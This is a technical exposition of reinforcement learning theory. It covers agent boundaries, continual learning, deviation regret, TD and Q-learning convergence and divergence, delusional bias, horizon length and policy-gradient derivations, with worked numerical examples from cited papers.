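A robot that picks every apple is optimal on one description and gets 60% of the optimum on the other. The last row is the same for both because we can estimate a given policy's expected return by running it and averaging the results. But Jiang notes that the optimal policy and its value can change with the description. So the claim that the robot maximises expected reward is incomplete unless we say where the robot ends and its environment begins. Drawing the line at the network's input would be reasonable, but only as a convention, because the camera has also discarded information and the network's first layers may discard more.

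The boundary also affects what theorists can prove. In Jiang's own example, a one-step task has only one available action, which pays 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half. The learner has a single candidate prediction, a reward of 0.5 every time. A standard result guarantees that the learned policy earns at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v* is the best possible expected reward, ε is the error from fitting predictions to limited data, and C reflects how well the data cover the available actions. The term ε_approx is the average squared gap between the best candidate prediction and the true expected reward. If C = 1 and ε = 0, the guarantee depends on where the boundary lies. If it lies where the two cases look alike, the true expected reward is 0.5, the prediction is exact, and the guarantee is 0.5. If it lies further out, where they look different, the true rewards are 1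 and 0. The prediction is wrong by 0.5 each time, ε_approx is 0.25, and the guarantee falls to −0.5, which is useless because the task's rewards are never negative. The learner has only one available action, so it earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions.

Jiang repairs the guarantee by stating its conditions only in terms of what the candidate predictions output, averaged over data that the learner's policies could produce. The guarantee is then 0.5 wherever the boundary lies. But it compares the learner with policies based on its own candidate predictions, which is a lower standard. A robot whose network sees only grey would have to match 0.3, and the guarantee would not show that the robot could have earned 0.5 with a colour picture.

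### A world too big to learn

The apple robot falls short because it discards information. A robot may also fall short because it has too little memory for what it sees. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips in each of 50 buildings, one building after another, and then starts again with the first. Each building has two lifts, one of which never works. The working lift is on the left in half the buildings and on the right in the others. The robot has room to remember only one side.

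If the robot settles on the left lift, half of its trips fail. If it switches lifts after every failure, it fails at most once per building, so at least 99% of its trips succeed. The buildings never change, so the robot has to keep relearning only because it can't store which lift to take in every building. A robot that could store 50 of these answers could stop relearning after a single round.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton generalised this idea in 2024 as the big world hypothesis. According to *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may be unable to learn the optimal solution and should keep updating an approximate one. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that when computation is limited, endless adaptation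 can be worthwhile even in an environment that never changes. On this account, the agent's regret, its shortfall compared with a better-informed strategy, typically persists instead of shrinking to zero.

Javed and Sutton expect the problem to persist as computers get faster, partly because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The paper contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different AI models are converging on the same representation of reality. If so, training in learned simulations might come to capture whatever generates the real world, and an agent trained there could then act well in the real world without further learning. The two views lead to different research programmes, and experiments have not settled either one.

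Sutton and Javed now have a commercial stake in how this question is answered. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

Lewandowski and colleagues treat the agent as a computation running inside its environment. They try to derive the agent's smallness from this instead of imposing a memory limit by hand. Conway's Game of Life is one environment that would allow this. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could be an agent, and the grid around that patch would always be larger.

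They also prove that an agent in this setting does worse if it stops learning, but the proof concerns their own objective, interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex yet predictable from its past experience. Their experiments measure interactivity as the amount by which continued learning reduces the agent's prediction error, compared with an agent that has stopped, so an agent that has stopped learning scores zero by construction. The result does not carry over to every reward. A thermostat needs to learn almost nothing, even in an enormous world, because very little of that world affects how well it does its job.

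### Learning that never stops

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define what it means for an agent never to stop learning. They start with a set of fixed behaviours called a basis, such as one for each possible setting of a network's parameters. A learning rule, such as gradient descent, picks a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point onwards, it behaves like one member of the basis whatever happens next. A continual learner never reaches such a point in any history that could occur. A continual reinforcement learning problem is one for which all the best agents are continual learners.

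Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world that switches between ten Markov decision processes, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Each switch moves the walls and rewards, and the agent can't see which process is active. The researchers ran two versions of Q-learning 250 times each. One gave new experience the same weight throughout when updating its estimates, and the other reduced this weight towards zero. The version that kept adapting earned more reward, which the researchers call unsurprising.

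Under this definition, whether the lift robot is a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If the basis consists of "always left" and "always right", a good robot keeps switching between them, so it is a continual learner. But "use the same lift if it worked last time, otherwise change" is also a fixed rule, provided that rules may refer to the previous trip. If the basis contains that rule, the same robot follows it forever and has nothing left to learn. The one fact the robot remembers counts as a parameter under the first basis and as part of the state under the second. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a degenerate case, every continual problem ceases to be one under some other choice of basis.

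They reply that any definition of learning needs some reference point, and that in practice designers can't choose the basis freely because memory and computing power limit what they can build. This is a good answer for an engineer with a particular network, but it means that whether an agent never stops learning depends on both the agent and how we divide it into a behaviour and a rule for changing behaviour.

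Abel and colleagues still define the best agent as the one with the highest performance in the environment, and performance may be the expected discounted return. Their change is to score the whole learning agent over its whole life, including its mistakes.

### Judging an agent by where it ended up

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) go further and replace the score. Estimating an expected return normally requires starting from the same point many times, which an agent with a single life cannot do. Where some choices are irreversible, as with the robot that can fall into a pit, the average reward per step may reflect only luck.

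They make almost no assumptions about the environment. They do assume that the agent's goal satisfies Bowling and colleagues' five axioms, so a reward function exists. They then ask whether the agent would have done better by systematically changing its policy. Such a change is a deviation, written φ. It might alter the action in one state, or replace the policy altogether with a fixed one. The deviation regret over T steps is

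ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[ Gₜ | φ applied from step t ] − E[ Gₜ | no deviation ] )

where Gₜ is the discounted return over the next H steps. Both expectations start from the history the agent really had at step t. The calculation therefore visits each situation the agent lived through, asks how much more it could have expected from there with the deviation, and averages the answers.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) call an agent hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if, in any environment, this regret approaches zero for every deviation in the set. If the set contains every fixed policy available to the agent, a hindsight rational agent must in the long run do about as well as any of those policies would have done from the situations the agent met.

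Elelimy and colleagues give an example with two states. Staying in the better state gives a reward of 2 per step, staying in the worse one gives 1, and switching gives −10. With γ = 0.5, the return from staying forever is 4 in the better state and 2 in the worse. If an agent starts in the better state and leaves it while exploring, the return from going back is −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8, so it does best to stay in the worse state. An evaluator who compares the agent with one that never left will record a loss forever. Deviation regret compares it only with what is possible from the worse state, so an agent that stays there has no regret. With γ above about 0.917, going back would give a higher return than staying, and an agent that stayed would have positive regret.

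The agent can estimate its deviation regret from its own experience if it always gives every action at least some minimum probability. It gives extra weight to stretches where it happened to act as the deviation would have. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true regret, but convergence can be slow. For example, if an agent chooses between two actions at random and the deviation prescribes one action at each step, only about one in a million twenty-step stretches will match the deviation throughout.

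The researchers removed the resets from a simulated swimming task and trained ten agents on it with PPO for 50 million steps. Every agent learned for a while, but all had failed by about 20 million steps. The researchers had saved copies of each network during training and used them as deviations. Once an agent had failed, its best saved copy almost always had a higher return. A fall in average reward would have been enough to reveal the failure, but the comparison also shows that the network could still represent a better policy, so the agent didn't fail because its network was too small. The experiment covered only one algorithm on one task, with commonly used settings.

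Unlike expected return, hindsight rationality can't rank agents. Suppose an agent's first move, made with no information, leads either to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that picks the first will have a higher expected return than a brilliant learner that picks the second. Elelimy and colleagues find that ranking unhelpful, but they concede that deviation regret can't provide a better one, because the two agents face different situations. Public leaderboards may still have to use expected return.

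A more serious problem is that the long-run criterion doesn't reflect irreversible mistakes. Suppose a program deletes a company's only copy of its records in its first week, then does the best possible work without them for ten years. The deletion raises the regret of only a few early steps, and their share of the average shrinks towards zero. By the long-run criterion, the program is as rational as one that kept the records, whereas expected return from the start would include the damage. Deviation regret is therefore a useful test of whether an agent is adapting, but a poor guide to whether it should have been deployed.

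### Network, algorithm or designer

The word "agent" has so far referred to both a policy and the process that changes it. In current practice, it could refer to at least three things: the network that chooses actions within an episode, the learning algorithm that changes the network over the course of training, or the designer who chooses the network, the algorithm and usually the reward. "The agent maximises reward" is a different claim in each case.

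If the agent is the network, "maximises expected return" means that, with the network's parameters fixed, no other actions would give a higher expected return in the same situations. Someone can test this after training is over, when no program is computing rewards. The network may still adapt within an episode. For example, a language model can run tests on its code and then correct an error, which changes its behaviour but not its parameters.

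The claim is ambiguous when applied to the learning algorithm. It could mean that the algorithm collects as much reward as possible during training, or that it ends training with the best policy. The two levers from the earlier example give a reward of 1 on 80% and 20% of pulls, respectively. One program tries each lever once and sticks with the one that gave a reward, tossing a coin if there was a tie. Another alternates between the levers for all 1,000 training pulls, then sticks with the one that gave a reward more often.

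| Program | Expected reward from 1,000 training pulls | Expected reward per pull afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tries each lever once | 680 | 0.68 |
| Alternates throughout | 500 | 0.80 |

The program that tries each lever once has a 20% chance of keeping the worse one, but it still earns more reward during training. The other program nearly always finishes with the better policy. Sutton and Barto's phrase about always trying to get more reward fits a learning algorithm better than a finished network, but we can't tell from it which of these two programs is the better maximiser.

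If a designer trains in a simulator and deploys only the finished policy, the alternating program is the obvious choice. But if the training pulls earn real money, that program needs about 1,500 further pulls to make up the difference in earnings.

If "the agent" means the designer, the claim that it maximises expected return is often false. The designer tries to maximise some other quantity, such as worms eaten, a benchmark score or sales. Sorg and colleagues gave their worm-hunting bird a reward that differed from their own goal, and a designer who dislikes the behaviour a reward has produced can replace the reward.

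The designer's search for good settings can also make an algorithm seem to need less experience than it did. The position paper *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers test each setting of an Atari program for 200 million frames, then report the best setting's results over 200 million frames. A designer who tries 50 settings has used 10 billion frames to make an agent that appears to have learned from 200 million. An agent that must learn throughout a single deployment cannot be tuned this way, because it has no earlier runs on which to test settings.

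## Value-learning algorithms and the expected return

On small problems, some value-learning algorithms provably end up with the policy that has the highest expected return. Such an algorithm estimates the expected return of each action in each state and favours the action with the highest estimate. It never computes J or checks whether a change to the policy has raised it, so whether it maximises expected return depends on whether its estimates lead to good actions.

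### The Bellman equation

With Gₜ for the return from step t onwards, the recursion that gave the gambler's values is

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Now average both sides over everything that can happen from state s under some policy. The left side becomes the value of s. On the right, the average of Gₜ₊₁ depends only on the next state s′, because in a Markov decision process it makes no difference how the agent got there. That average is the value of s′, so

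V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. There is one for each state, and together they determine the policy's values.

Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, give an example with two states, A and B. From either state, one action leads to A with a probability of 80% and otherwise to B, and the other action leads to B with a probability of 80% and otherwise to A. The reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for any other move, so the best policy always heads for B. With γ = 0.5, its values satisfy

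V(A) = 0.5 × [ 0.8V(B) + 0.2V(A) ]

V(B) = 0.8 × [ 1 + 0.5V(B) ] + 0.2 × 0.5V(A)

The solution is V(A) = 0.64 and V(B) = 1.44.

A similar equation describes the best policy without naming it. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. An agent that knows Q only has to pick the action with the highest number in its current state.

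### Learning values from experience

Solving these equations directly requires the transition probabilities, which an agent usually doesn't know. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, uses experience instead. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it changes one estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is the step size, r + γV(s′) is the target, and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. Suppose both estimates in the two-state example start at 0 and α = 0.1. The first time the agent stays in B, the target is 1, so V(B) rises to 0.1. If the agent then moves to A, the target is 0.5 × 0 = 0, and V(B) falls to 0.09. When it moves back to B, the target is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, so V(A) rises to 0.0045.

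Basing a target on another estimate is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the attempt ends and use the actual return as the target. That avoids relying on estimates that may be wrong, but returns vary a lot from one attempt to the next, and some tasks never end.

Q-learning applies the same idea to the equation for the best policy:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

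Murphy traces the update along a row of three cells, where leaving the last cell gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and all estimates starting at 0, the first attempt that reaches the end sets the value of moving forward from the last cell to 1. The second sets the middle cell's value to 0.9, and the third sets the first cell's to 0.81. In this run, information about the reward moves back one cell per attempt.

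Q-learning's target uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so it can learn about the best policy from data that another policy produced. This is called off-policy learning. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its random exploratory actions.

### When the algorithm finds the best policy

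Q-learning converges to the correct values with probability one under the following conditions. The problem has finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1. The algorithm keeps a separate table entry for every state-action pair, and the agent tries every pair infinitely often. The step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Once the values have converged, choosing the action with the highest entry in each state is optimal. SARSA also reaches the best policy if the agent's random exploration fades to nothing.

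Repeated updates pull every entry in the table towards the right value because discounting shrinks errors. If no entry is wrong by more than 10, the average target is wrong by at most 10γ, since neither averaging nor taking a maximum can enlarge the largest error.

The definition of reinforcement learning fits an algorithm best here, but the theorem is about the final estimates, not the reward collected during learning. An agent that acts at random forever satisfies the conditions, and its table converges to the optimal values while it collects only as much reward as a random policy. The conditions also require trying every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible for a robot that can fall into a pit unless someone lifts it out each time.

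With limited experience, even a table of values can be badly wrong, because Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. In an example from Murphy, one action ends the attempt with a reward of 0. Another leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If there are ten of these and the agent has recorded one reward for each, the highest recorded reward will average about 1.4, so Q-learning will usually favour the second action even though it loses on average. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the next action and another to evaluate it.

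### Sharing parameters between states

Chess has too many positions for a table, so practical programs compute values from a smaller set of parameters w, usually the weights of a neural network. The TD update becomes

w ← w + α[ r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s) ] ∇V_w(s)

where ∇V_w(s) is the direction that raises the estimate for s fastest. This looks like gradient descent on the squared TD error, but it isn't, because the target also depends on w. The true gradient has an extra term for the effect of w on the target. TD learning leaves that term out and treats the target as a constant.

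In general, the TD update isn't the gradient of any other function either. Suppose one state always leads to a second, which ends the attempt. The update to the first state's value depends on the second state's value, with a coefficient of γ, but the update to the second state's value doesn't depend on the first's. If the two updates formed the gradient of a smooth function, these effects would be equal, so no such function exists. Exceptions include a random walk in which the agent makes each move as often as its reverse.

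This example uses a table, where TD learning still works. Shared parameters can make it fail. Suppose the estimated values of two states are w and 2w, and there are no rewards anywhere. Every policy then has a return of 0, and w = 0 gives the right value for both states. A move from the first state to the second has a TD error of 2γw − w, so the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w(1 + α(2γ − 1))

If γ is above one half, each repetition moves w further from 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8% each time and is about 2,200 times its original size after 100 repetitions. Each update raises the estimate for the first state towards its target, but it also raises the target by more.

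In ordinary experience, the agent would go on from the second state. If that next step ends the attempt, its target is 0 and its update subtracts 4αw. At γ = 0.9, the estimates then diverge only if the data include the first step more than five times as often as the final one, which can happen when the data come from another policy.

Murphy describes the dangerous combination as function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. TD learning converges when the data come from the policy under evaluation and the estimates are linear in the parameters. Liu and Olshevsky, in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain this by showing that the update is so closely related to the gradient of a certain function that convergence proofs for gradient descent apply almost unchanged. But that result is for a fixed policy. Fairbank and Alonso (2011), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement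 Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, give examples where the estimates diverge when the agent acts greedily, always choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Some of these examples use versions of TD learning and SARSA with full returns and no bootstrapping.

### Repairs for divergence

An obvious fix is to use the true gradient of the squared TD error. In the example with w and 2w, this shrinks w by 6.4% at each step. But it can converge to the wrong values when the environment is random. Suppose a start state leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which gives 0. With γ = 1, the true values of the three states are 0.5, 1 and 0. These values leave a TD error of 0.5 or −0.5 on every first move, and the algorithm can reduce the average squared error by moving the values of the good and bad states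 closer together. It settles on 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, even with a table and unlimited data. Ordinary TD learning finds the true values, although its updates here are not the gradient of any function.

Gradient TD methods minimise a different function, chosen because its minimum approximates the values well. Murphy presents this as a general way to guarantee convergence on off-policy data. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the values but not the quality of the policy derived from them.

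Another repair is the target network, which became standard after its use in DQN, the Atari-playing program. The targets come from a frozen copy of the network that the program updates only occasionally. Murphy calls this a heuristic, and it doesn't stop the growth in the example with values w and 2w. If the frozen copy has w = 1, the target is 1.8, and training moves the live network towards it. When the program updates the copy, the target rises again, to as much as 3.24, and so on without limit. Target networks slow the growth, but guarantees for them need further conditions, such as enough parameters to fit the states separately.

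Murphy reports a recent proof that covers neural networks trained on off-policy data. It requires that the last layer's weights stay bounded, that the layer before it be wide enough to represent the true values, and that the inputs be normalised.

### Better estimates, worse policies

Convergence does not guarantee good actions, because more accurate value estimates can lead to worse choices. Suppose, as Weaver and Baxter do, that two states are worth 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 have a squared error of 25 for each state but rank the states correctly. Estimates of 7 and 8 have a squared error of 9 for each state but rank them incorrectly, so an agent that relied on them would choose the worse state.

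Weaver and Baxter then show TD learning making this exchange. In their two-state example, they estimate the value of A as 2w and the value of B as w. No w fits the true values of 0.64 and 1.44, but any negative w ranks B above A, which is all the best policy needs. They started at w = −10 and let the algorithm learn from data produced by the best policy. It converged to w = 0.88:

| w | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Average squared error | Greedy policy | Its average reward per step |
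|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −20 | −10 | 189.9 | head for B | 0.64 |
| −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.77 | head for B | 0.64 |
| 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.50 | head for A | 0.04 |

The algorithm worked as intended, since w = 0.88 gives the smallest error possible with these estimates. But acting on the estimates at w = 0.88 means following the worst available policy, while those in the middle row have a larger error and lead to the best policy.

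Weaver and Baxter found a milder version of the effect in backgammon. About half of their programs got worse for a while during training, then recovered. To see why, they took a network from one of these declines, held it fixed, and trained a copy on the games it played. The copy's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 0.46 to 0.30. During part of that decline, its error in estimating values also fell by about half.

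There is a limit to how bad a greedy policy can be. If every estimate is within ε of the best policy's values, one next state may look better than it is by ε and another worse by ε. The agent can then pick an action that costs it up to 2γε. If it repeats the mistake at every step, the total loss is

2γε / (1 − γ)

Baxter and Bartlett point out in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (about 2000) that some problems reach this limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the loss in such a problem is 19.8, while the return is at most 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

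Some researchers have cited the limit as a reason to learn values, since it implies that nearly perfect estimates give a nearly optimal policy. Baxter and Bartlett object that most algorithms minimise an average squared error, which can be small even if a few estimates are far off. They add that in hard problems, even the best available approximation leaves ε too large for the limit to be useful. They propose adjusting the policy directly instead. Weaver and Baxter still learn values, but train on differences in value between states that the agent could reach next. They prove that this never makes the policy worse in the two-state example.

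*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) reports that learning can go wrong even when the network is large enough to represent the best policy and evaluate it without error. It traces the failure to the cycle of evaluating a policy and then acting greedily on the resulting values. The failure can occur even when those values come from full returns.

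### Choices that no single policy can make

Another problem is that Q-learning takes the best action at each next state separately, so a target may be based on a combination of actions that no setting of the network's parameters could produce. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier call the resulting error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018).

Their example has four states in a row, with γ = 1. Going forward through all four gives a reward of 2 at the end. Stopping in the first state gives a reward of 0.3 and, with probability 0.1, moves the agent to the fourth state. Stopping in any other state gives no reward. The estimated value of going forward is 0.8θ in the first two states and −θ in the last two, where θ is a single parameter. The estimated value of stopping is fixed at 0 in the second and third states. A positive θ makes the agent go forward in the second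 state but stop in the third, and a negative θ does the reverse, so no value of θ makes it go forward in both.

The best policy that these estimates allow is to stop at the first state and go forward at the fourth if the agent lands there. Its expected return is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Q-learning doesn't find this policy. A negative θ gives going forward from the third state a high value, and this becomes the target for going forward from the second. Raising the estimate for going forward from the second state pushes θ up, which lowers the value for the third again. When the agent takes a random action half the time, the updates settle at θ ≈ −0.235, where the agent stops at the fourth state as well and the expected return is only 0.3.

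Lu and colleagues also show that training with a discount factor that doesn't match the objective can help. In one of their examples, the objective is the undiscounted return, but Q-learning with γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward, finds a policy with a higher undiscounted return than Q-learning with γ = 1 does.

Lu and colleagues remove delusional bias by recording which choices each value depends on and discarding combinations that no parameters allow. They prove that this finds the best policy in a restricted set when the values are stored in a table. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, offer a version for neural networks that needs less computation. It penalises inconsistent targets and keeps several candidate networks. Lu and colleagues argue that bigger networks don't remove the problem, because any network of finite size rules out some combinations of actions. This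 establishes that the bias can occur in a network of any finite size, but not how much return a large network loses to it on an ordinary task.

### Long tasks and large datasets

Bootstrapping also gets harder as tasks get longer. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that along a fixed sequence of states with γ = 1, the error in a state's estimated value equals the sum of the one-step errors from that state onward. Suppose each estimate in a 1,000-step task is 0.01 higher than its target. The average squared TD error is only 0.0001, but the estimate for the first state is too high by 10. If the one-step errors are instead independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the first state's estimate grows with the square root of the task's length, to about 0.3 here.

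Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data solves the problem. They trained four standard methods on recordings of simulated robots, with up to a billion steps per environment, about a thousand times the usual amount. One method only imitated the recorded behaviour, and the other three learned values. All four methods failed completely at the hardest of the four tasks, which involved moving cubes with a robot arm. A network with 35 times as many parameters did better on some tasks but still couldn't solve that one.

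Park and colleagues used a simpler task to measure the errors directly. The agent must choose the right action in each of up to 4,096 states in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 rewards before bootstrapping, so that it needs far fewer bootstrapping steps between the start and the end. The ordinary version's values were much further from the true values, especially in states far from the end, but the training loss did not reveal this because the two versions had similar TD errors. Adding up more rewards before bootstrapping also helped on the robot tasks, though no method mastered all four.

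Longer targets are less reliable when the data contain mistakes. A 64-step target includes the consequences of the recorded agent's actions in those steps, so one bad action makes the state before it look worse than it is. When Xu and colleagues put occasional wrong actions into the data for a similar task, the 64-step version failed. The one-step version was unaffected by the wrong actions but still got worse as the task got longer.

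The paper's own method extends a target through a recorded action only if the network rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On six sets of simulated robot tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time after further practice in the simulator, compared with 49% for the best method with a fixed target length. About 77% of its targets still covered a single step, so the gain came mostly from choosing which targets to extend. That choice depends on the network's ranking of actions, which may be wrong.

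Treating several actions as one decision also shortens a task. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon changes the learning problem and can permanently destroy information. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a method that committed to eight actions at a time always solved one of the cube tasks but never got a simulated humanoid through a maze. They attribute the failure partly to the larger number of possible action sequences and partly to the agent's inability to correct itself until it has taken all eight actions.

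## Policy-gradient algorithms and the expected return

Baxter and Bartlett adjusted the policy's parameters θ directly instead of learning values. Policy-gradient algorithms do this by estimating ∇J, the direction in which changing θ raises expected return fastest, and taking a small step in that direction. Calculating ∇J is hard because J averages over all possible trajectories, and their probabilities depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

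### Deriving REINFORCE

Let p(τ) be the probability of a whole attempt τ under the policy, and R(τ) its return. Then J = Σ p(τ)R(τ). Changing θ affects only the probabilities, so ∇J = Σ ∇p(τ)R(τ). This sum is not yet an average over attempts, so running the policy doesn't estimate it. The derivative of log p is ∇p/p, which gives the identity ∇p = p∇log p. Substituting it gives

∇J = Σ p(τ)R(τ)∇log p(τ) = E[ R(τ)∇log p(τ) ]

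The right-hand side is an average over attempts, so an algorithm can estimate it from a sample of them. The probability of an attempt is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all its actions and transitions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the actions' terms depend on θ:

∇log p(τ) = Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The transition probabilities no longer appear, so the algorithm needs no model of the environment. It runs the policy, computes the change to θ that would make each action more likely, and multiplies that change by the return. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, called REINFORCE, in 1992. Since an action can't affect earlier rewards, most versions count only the rewards that come after it.

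We can check the result on the two levers that give a reward of 1 on 80% and 20% of pulls. Let the policy pull the better lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), whose slope is p(1 − p). The expected reward is 0.2 + 0.6p, so ∇J = 0.6p(1 − p). REINFORCE doesn't use this formula. It uses ∇log π, which is 1 − p for the better lever and −p for the worse one, and its average update is

p × 0.8 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.2 × (−p) = 0.6p(1 − p)

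The average update is exactly the gradient. It stays the same if we subtract a fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward. At p = 0.5, the possible updates are:

| Lever | Reward | Probability | Update, no baseline | Update, baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Better | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Worse | 1 | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Worse | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
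| Average | | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The baseline reduces the variance of the updates from 0.10 to 0.04. A baseline of 10 would also leave the average update at 0.15, but each update would be about 5 or −5, so the algorithm would need far more pulls to find the right direction.

A baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π there is 0, and subtracting a baseline that is fixed for that state doesn't change the average update. When a language model answers the same problem several times, each answer's baseline can be the average score of the other answers. Lambert notes that leaving out the answer's own score keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. Including it, as in the earlier scheme with eight answers, shrinks the average update by an eighth without changing its direction.

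REINFORCE best fits the definition of reinforcement learning as maximising expected return. Its average update is ∇J, and a small enough step along ∇J raises J unless the gradient is zero. In the lever example, an average step with a step size of 0.1 raises the expected reward by about 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225. A single step can still lower it, because the gradient estimate from one sample may point the wrong way.

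### Adding a critic

In a long attempt, the return depends on much more than any single action, so REINFORCE's updates are very noisy. Actor-critic algorithms reduce the noise by training a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function. If the critic is used only as a baseline, its errors can add noise but not bias.

Most programs also use the critic in place of some or all of the later rewards. In the simplest version, the weight on an action is the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s). Errors in V(s′) do bias this update. When two actions give the same immediate reward but lead to different states, a critic that ranks those states in the wrong order, as in Weaver and Baxter's example, makes the worse action more likely on average. As in value learning, adding up several real rewards before bootstrapping gives less bias and more noise.

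Code that mishandles time limits can also bias the critic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses the difference between an attempt that ends because, for example, a robot falls over, and one that the program stops at a time limit. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and γ = 0.99. If it could walk forever, each state would be worth 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall sets the target for the last step to 1 instead of 100.

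Discounting in the critic introduces bias when the designer cares about the undiscounted total. For tasks that never end, Baxter and Bartlett prove that the error in the estimated gradient of the average reward is at most proportional to (1 − γ) times the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting which later states are likely. They treat the choice of γ as a trade-off, because raising it reduces this error but makes the estimates noisier.

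Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested the trade-off on simulated robots, with undiscounted return as the goal. The best γ for PPO's critic was always below 1. Noise was only part of the reason, because agents with γ = 1 did much worse on four of six tasks when the critic was given extra sampled transitions, which should have reduced noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that undiscounted values are harder for a network to learn.

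### The missing discount weight

When the objective is the discounted return, the gradient is

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The discount appears twice here. Inside Q, it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after an action. The factor γᵗ reduces the weight of the action itself if it comes late in the attempt. Most programs keep the discount inside Q and leave out γᵗ. If they included γᵗ with γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 would have a weight of 0.007, so the network would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step attempt.

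Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the update without γᵗ is the gradient of some other function. They proved that it need not be the gradient of any function. Their example has two states. In the first, the agent goes on to the second with probability p and otherwise ends the attempt. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability q and otherwise nothing. A separate parameter controls each probability, θ₁ for p and θ₂ for q, in the same way as for the levers. The discounted return is γpq, and the two components of the update are:

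| | With γᵗ | Without γᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| Change to θ₁ | γ p(1 − p) q | γ p(1 − p) q |
| Change to θ₂ | γ p q(1 − q) | p q(1 − q) |

As with TD learning, the update can be the gradient of a function only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, meaning that the parameters affect each other's updates equally. Without γᵗ, the derivative of θ₁'s update with respect to θ₂ is γp(1 − p)q(1 − q), while the derivative of θ₂'s update with respect to θ₁ is p(1 − p)q(1 − q). These differ for every γ below 1 and every value of the parameters, so this update, like TD learning's, is not the gradient of any function.

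An update that fails this test can still be useful. In this example, each component of the update has the same sign as the matching component of the true gradient, so p and q still rise towards 1, their values under the best policy.

Nota and Thomas give another example in which the update leads to the worst policy. The agent chooses action A with the same probability p in every state, and γ = 0. In the first state, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. In the next, A gives −2 and later leads to 100, while B gives 2 and later leads to −100. Always choosing A is best whether one counts only the first reward or all of them.

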